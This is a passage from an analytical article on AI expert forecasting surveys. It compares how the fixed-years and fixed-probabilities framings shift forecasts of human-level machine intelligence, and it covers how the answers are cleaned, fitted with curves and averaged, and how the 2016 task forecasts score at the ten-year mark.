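| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Researchers' median dates were earlier under fixed probabilities than under fixed years. The medians reached a 10% chance at 5 years rather than 10, and a 50% chance at 20 years rather than 40. One can compare the framings at the same dates by drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities medians and reading off the values.

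| Years ahead | Fixed years (median answer) | Fixed probabilities (interpolated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 13 points |
| 20 | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 40 | 50% | 77% | 27 points |

The 20-year comparison is the most reliable because it needs no interpolation. Half of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date at 20 years or sooner, which means they thought HLMI was at least 50% likely by then. If the framing made no difference, about half of the fixed-years group would also have given a probability of at least 50% for 20 years, and their median would have been about 50%, but it was 30%.

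The other two rows depend on the straight lines. The fixed-probabilities medians imply only that the chance is between 10% and 50% at 10 years and between 50% and 90% at 40 years. The fixed-years medians are at the bottom of both ranges. They would fit the other group's answers only if the chance of HLMI hardly rose between years 5 and 10, or between years 20 and 40, which few people are likely to believe.

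The more extreme respondents show a similar pattern. Optimists in the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance within 7 years (the 15th percentile of answers for the 50% date), while those in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance within 10 years (the 85th percentile of answers for that year). The first group of optimists reached 90% at 15 years, but the second gave 75% for 20 years. Sceptics gave a 20-year chance of 10% under fixed probabilities and 4% under fixed years. These percentiles are coarse because people like round numbers, but the 20-year answers are lower under fixed years for optimists, sceptics and the median respondent.

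The gap also appears for single occupations. When asked about retail salespeople using fixed years, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do the whole job by 2043. When asked using fixed probabilities, about 85% of researchers said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

ESPAI also asks some participants about the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation rather than every task. This change of wording affects the answers even more than the framing does. In 2023, the combined 50% date was 2116 for all occupations and 2047 for all tasks, although the two events seem nearly the same. For occupations, the median answers under fixed probabilities were 40, 70 and 100 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. Under fixed years, they were 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A 10% chance therefore came at 40 years in one framing and 50 in the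 other, a proportionally smaller gap than for HLMI.

### What could cause the gap

Nobody has established the cause, and Zhang and colleagues name it as a question for future research. The explanations below are all conjecture, but they can be checked against the raw answers.

Anchoring on the dates in the question could explain later forecasts for HLMI. A researcher who would otherwise have said 20 years might see "40 years" and start to expect HLMI around then. But dates earlier than a researcher's own estimate should have the opposite effect. In the question about all occupations, every date shown was earlier than the 70 years that researchers gave for an even chance, so anchoring should have made the fixed-years forecasts earlier. Instead, the median chance at 50 years was 10%, again the lowest value that fits the fixed-probabilities answers.

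The dates may still have some influence. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed the fixed years for the narrower milestones from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 repeated milestones came out earlier than in 2016, even though the new question asked when someone would achieve the milestone and make it public, which is more demanding than asking when it would be feasible. Among the people who answered both surveys under fixed probabilities, where the numbers in the question had not changed, milestone forecasts moved later (p = 0.041). Anchoring on dates would produce this pattern. But the people who took both surveys were a small separate group, and AI systems had become much better at language in the meantime, so real changes of opinion could also have moved the forecasts.

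Anchoring on the probabilities shown would explain only part of the difference. Suppose that researchers settle on a likely date, give it as the 50% answer, and move too little from it in either direction, as people often did in laboratory studies of variable-interval questions. Their 90% date would then be too early, which fits the gap at 40 years. But their 10% date would be too late, whereas the surveys found an earlier 10% date under fixed probabilities (5 years) than under fixed years. Ranges that are too narrow also would not change the 50% date, where the gap is clearest.

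The scales also differ, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but a number of years has no upper limit. Very large answers can therefore raise the mean. Some participants typed "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years, so the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. However, this makes forecasts later under fixed probabilities, which is the reverse of the observed gap, and it has little effect on medians. The limits on the probability scale might instead push answers towards the middle, but that would not explain why researchers gave 30% rather than 50%, which is already the middle of the scale.

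The SRI interviewers had noticed a habit that may be more relevant: people give similar probabilities whatever the length of the period. Staël von Holstein and Matheson called this "time bias" in their 1978 manual. Someone might give a new product a 30% chance of failing within one year and about the same chance of failing within five. Similarly, Murphy and Winkler's forecasters in Denver hardly widened their ranges for a longer lead time.

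The strict form of time bias cannot account for the HLMI answers, which rose from 10% at 10 years to 50% at 40 years. It would also make the answers for short periods too high, and there is no sign of that at 10 years. A weaker form, in which people raise the probability for a longer period but not by enough, fits better. On the straight-line comparison, the median answer under fixed years is 13 points lower than under fixed probabilities at 10 years and 27 points lower at 40. The survey on subjective experience also fits the weaker form, since its curve is flatter under fixed dates.

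The order of the questions could produce this weaker form. Both versions of the HLMI question start at the low end, with the 10-year date or the 10% chance. If researchers anchor on their first answer and adjust upwards too little, they will give probabilities that are too low under fixed years and dates that are too early under fixed probabilities. Forecasts would then be later under fixed years than under fixed probabilities, as the surveys found. Surveys could easily test this by asking half of the participants about 40 years or 90% first. Anchoring does not readily explain why the first answers also seem to differ, with a 10% chance at 10 years under fixed years and at 5 years under fixed probabilities.

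Misreading the question could have a similar effect. A participant may take "in 20 years" to mean the decade after the first 10 years and give the probability for that decade alone. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the period grew, which is impossible for cumulative probabilities. Seven of them also gave answers that added up to 100%, as if the dates marked separate periods. Grace and colleagues removed these answers, but a participant who misread the question and happened to give rising numbers would have stayed in the data and made the fixed-years forecasts too late.

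Finally, the fixed-probabilities question assumes that the milestone will become 90% likely at some point. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can easily give low percentages under fixed years, but under fixed probabilities has to think of typing "never". Dreksler and colleagues suggest that this may have made their fixed-probabilities forecasts too early, since their form did not accept "never". Asking for a number of years may also lead people to picture the event happening, while asking how likely it is may bring obstacles to mind. That would lower the fixed-years answers at every date, as in the HLMI data. But any such effect should have been at least as strong in the survey on subjective experience, where respondents gave a median chance of 10% (researchers) or 25% (the public) that a system with subjective experience would never exist. In that survey, the 50% dates did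 not differ significantly between the two framings.

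## Combining the two framings and testing their accuracy

ESPAI's headline results give a single date for each milestone. To get it, Grace and colleagues clean the answers, fit a curve to each participant's three points and average the curves.

### Cleaning the answers

Participants can make different mistakes under each framing. Those given fixed years can report probabilities that fall over time, or treat the three dates as separate periods. Those given fixed probabilities can put their dates in the wrong order, type a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years such as 10, or type "never".

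In 2023, Grace and colleagues deleted the contradictory answers, which came from 196 participants, and corrected most other mistakes. They subtracted 2023 from calendar years, read "<20" as 20, and replaced "never" with a number so large that its exact size did not affect their results.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 196 fall under each framing, so it can't show whether AI researchers contradict themselves less often in the fixed-interval format, as the participants in the experiments did.

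### Fitting and averaging the curves

The curve is a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times because it starts at zero and has no upper limit. It has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ, and gives the probability that the milestone arrives within t years as

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. Changing θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and changing k alters its shape. For each participant, a program finds the k and θ that minimise

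(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where each t is a number of years and each p is the probability that goes with it. Under fixed years the survey supplies the t's and the participant supplies the p's, and under fixed probabilities it is the other way round. The formula measures errors in probability in both cases, even when the participant's own answers were dates.

A gamma curve can fit the answers well. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives chances of 10%, 50% and 88% at those times.

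Grace and colleagues then average the curves at each date, giving the two framings equal weight. If the fixed-years curves average 30% at 20 years and the fixed-probabilities curves average 50%, the combined figure is 40%. The published date is when the combined curve reaches 50%. For HLMI in 2023, that was 24 years away, compared with 17 and 34 years for the two framings separately.

For milestones that researchers expect soon, half of this result depends heavily on the choice of curve. The earliest date in the fixed-years questions is 10 years away, so the values of a fixed-years curve in the first decade come from the gamma formula rather than anything the participant said about those years.

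### How much the choice of curve matters

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and objected to both the gamma distribution and the fitting method. A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two points, but generally not through three. When the curve can't match all three, least squares tends to fit two closely and the third poorly. In the worst fits that Adamczewski examined, the poorly fitted point was always the 10% or 90% answer.

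One participant, for example, gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.98%. The participant had left a 1 in 10 chance that the milestone would take longer, and the curve left about 1 in 7,000. Squared error treats this as a miss of 10 percentage points, no worse than 60% in place of 50%. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

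Log loss, measured relative to the best possible score for each answer, is about 27 times as high for the miss at 150 years as for the miss from 50% to 60%.

Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the least-squares fits were extremely poor. Yet the combined forecast changed little when Adamczewski switched to log loss, to other standard distributions, or to flexible curves that pass through all three points. Adamczewski developed the flexible curves, which are proprietary, so the finding that they make little difference is not self-serving. Adamczewski does not fully understand why the effect is so small, but averaging explains part of it. If 15% of the curves are wrong by 10 points in the same direction, they shift the average by only 1.5 points.

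### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Whether to average probabilities or dates matters more. Grace and colleagues fix a date and average the probabilities. An analyst could instead fix a probability and average the dates, but this gives absurd results if anyone answers "never". Suppose three researchers say an event will reach a 50% chance in 10 years, in 20 years and never. If "never" is coded as 100 million years, the mean is about 33 million years. If the same three give chances of 80%, 50% and 0% that the event happens within 20 years, the mean is a sensible 43%.

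For these two framings, averaging the times and averaging the probabilities give similar results. The median times until an even chance of HLMI are 40 years in one framing and 20 in the other, which average to 30 years. Averaging the probabilities instead, interpolating linearly between the answers, gives about 29 years.

One weakness of the mean of probabilities is that it barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. If one researcher answers 10% and another answers 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second researcher answers 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use it on the survey because so many participants answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can push the result to 0% or 100%.

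Adamczewski chose the median, which gives the same curve whether taken across probabilities or across dates, but reported "very low" confidence that this was an improvement. The median curve is steeper than the mean curve. It starts lower because a few optimists raise the mean at early dates, and ends higher because a few sceptics lower it at late dates.

### One figure or two

Adamczewski argues for a single headline figure on the grounds that readers will pick one anyway. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for all tasks, and none gave only the much later date for all occupations. Adamczewski's headline figure combines the two questions as well as the two framings, and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

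An analyst also needs the combined curves to compare forecasts for the same calendar year across survey rounds. The fixed-years questions count from the date of the survey, so "in 10 years" meant 2032 in one round and 2033 in the next.

An analyst can track changes in opinion with one framing alone, because a steady bias in that framing largely cancels out when comparing two rounds that both used it. In the fixed-probabilities group, the 50% date for HLMI moved about 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 17 years, while the combined figure moved 13 years earlier.

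Combining the two framings into a single date hides more information than it adds. Equal weighting would be a good correction if one framing gave dates that were too early and the other gave dates that were too late by a similar amount, but nobody has shown that. Grace and colleagues averaged the framings in 2016 because they found "no clear guidance" on which was more accurate, and in 2023 they wrote that they still did not know. The confidence bands around their combined curves cover only the chance variation in who answered, so a larger sample would narrow the bands but not the gap between the framings. Both papers plot the framings separately in supplementary figures, and those two curves belong beside the combined estimate.

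### Scores so far

Nobody can yet grade the HLMI forecasts, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The best substitute is the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrower tasks. The survey counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts in February 2023, using the Brier score without the factor of 2 in Murphy and Winkler's version, so that answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. The median forecasts scored 0.21. Multiplying every date by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and dividing by 1.2 worsened it to 0.24.

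These scores cover only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the first fixed-years date was still three years away. Making the dates later imitates the fixed-years framing, so the worse score of 0.25 is evidence against that framing. The evidence is weak because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last of the researchers' probabilities whose date had passed. For example, a 50% date of 5 years counted as 50% at the 5.5-year mark, but multiplying it by 1.2 moved it to 6 years, so the forecast counted as 10%.

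In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 50% dates from the same framing. Six tasks came earlier than the 2016 researchers expected, and six came later or were overdue. The 2022 survey's 50% dates for the same tasks were much less accurate. Nine tasks had come earlier than those dates and none later, and some of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. Since the fixed-probabilities dates were about right in 2016 but much too late in 2022, it is hard to credit the framing for the good result in 2016.

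### The ten-year mark

The 2016 survey ran in May and June, so the first date in its fixed-years questions arrived in mid-2026, and both framings can now be scored at that date. Grace (2017) reported that the median researcher expected either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, depending on the framing.

The median answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) can be used to compare the two framings task by task. If straight lines are drawn between the fixed-probabilities answers, that framing gives a higher chance at ten years than the fixed-years framing for 23 tasks, the same chance for five and a lower chance for four. Adding up the probabilities gives an expected total of about 18 tasks achieved by mid-2026 under fixed probabilities and 13 under fixed years.

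Laundry is one of the clearest cases where the two framings gave different answers. The task was to fold it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The median chance of this happening within ten years was 90% under fixed probabilities and 55% under fixed years. The combined forecast in 2016 put it 5.6 years away, around the start of 2022.

Levermore and Alexander both judged the task unmet in 2023, and it apparently remained unmet at the ten-year mark. In March 2026, Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare* (2026) described folding laundry as something robots simply can't do. In October, The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) still called laundry "the real test". In December, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) reported robots folding a single towel, which falls well short of matching a shop worker on a pile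 of mixed clothes. The definition of "feasible" leaves some doubt, since a lab might have been able to do the task within a year but not tried.

AI achieved other tasks much earlier than expected. Alexander reports that ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey ended, and that judges ruled it had achieved five of the tasks. The researchers had put the 50% dates for those five between four and ten years away.

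### Why early arrivals prove little

It is tempting to conclude that ChatGPT's early successes favour fixed probabilities and that the laundry result favours fixed years. Both conclusions follow almost automatically from the direction of the gap. Suppose the chance of a task by some date is a under fixed years and b under fixed probabilities, with b higher. If AI achieves the task, the fixed-years penalty is larger by

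(1 − a)² − (1 − b)² = (b − a)(2 − a − b)

which is always positive. If AI does not achieve it, the fixed-probabilities penalty is larger by b² − a², which is also always positive. The framing with the higher probability wins on every success and loses on every failure, whatever the researchers know.

The ten tasks that Levermore judged AI had achieved by 2023 show how misleading this can be. The table gives the average penalty at the ten-year mark, counting probabilities above 90% as 90%. It also includes an imaginary forecaster who knows nothing and answers 90% for every task.

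| | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities | Always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks achieved by 2023 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Laundry, not achieved | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

On the ten successes, the fixed-probabilities framing was more accurate than the fixed-years framing, and the ignorant forecaster easily beat both. Anyone who tests the framings on a collection of surprising AI achievements will get the same result.

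A fair test would have to cover all 32 tasks, including those not achieved by mid-2026. Judges who had not seen the forecasts would decide which tasks had been achieved by then, and an analyst would score every participant's probability for that date. Because the survey assigned the framings at random, a difference in average penalty larger than chance would explain would show which framing had done better over that decade.

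That still would not show which framing draws out more knowledge, since AI may have happened to progress at a pace that suited one of them. To remove this advantage, the analyst could stretch or shrink all the curves in each framing by a single constant, chosen to give the lowest penalty on some of the tasks, and then score the adjusted curves on the rest. If fixed probabilities still scored better, their earlier dates alone could not explain the result. It would mean that the researchers given fixed probabilities had better judged which tasks would come first, or how sure to be about each.

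The analyst should hold back whole groups of tasks, such as all the robotics or all the language tasks, rather than a random half. A single system, ChatGPT, achieved five of the tasks at once, so the 32 tasks amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests. The 2016 sample is also small, with between 24 and 52 participants per task across both framings. The 2023 survey had around 250 per task, but its first fixed-years date is not until 2033.
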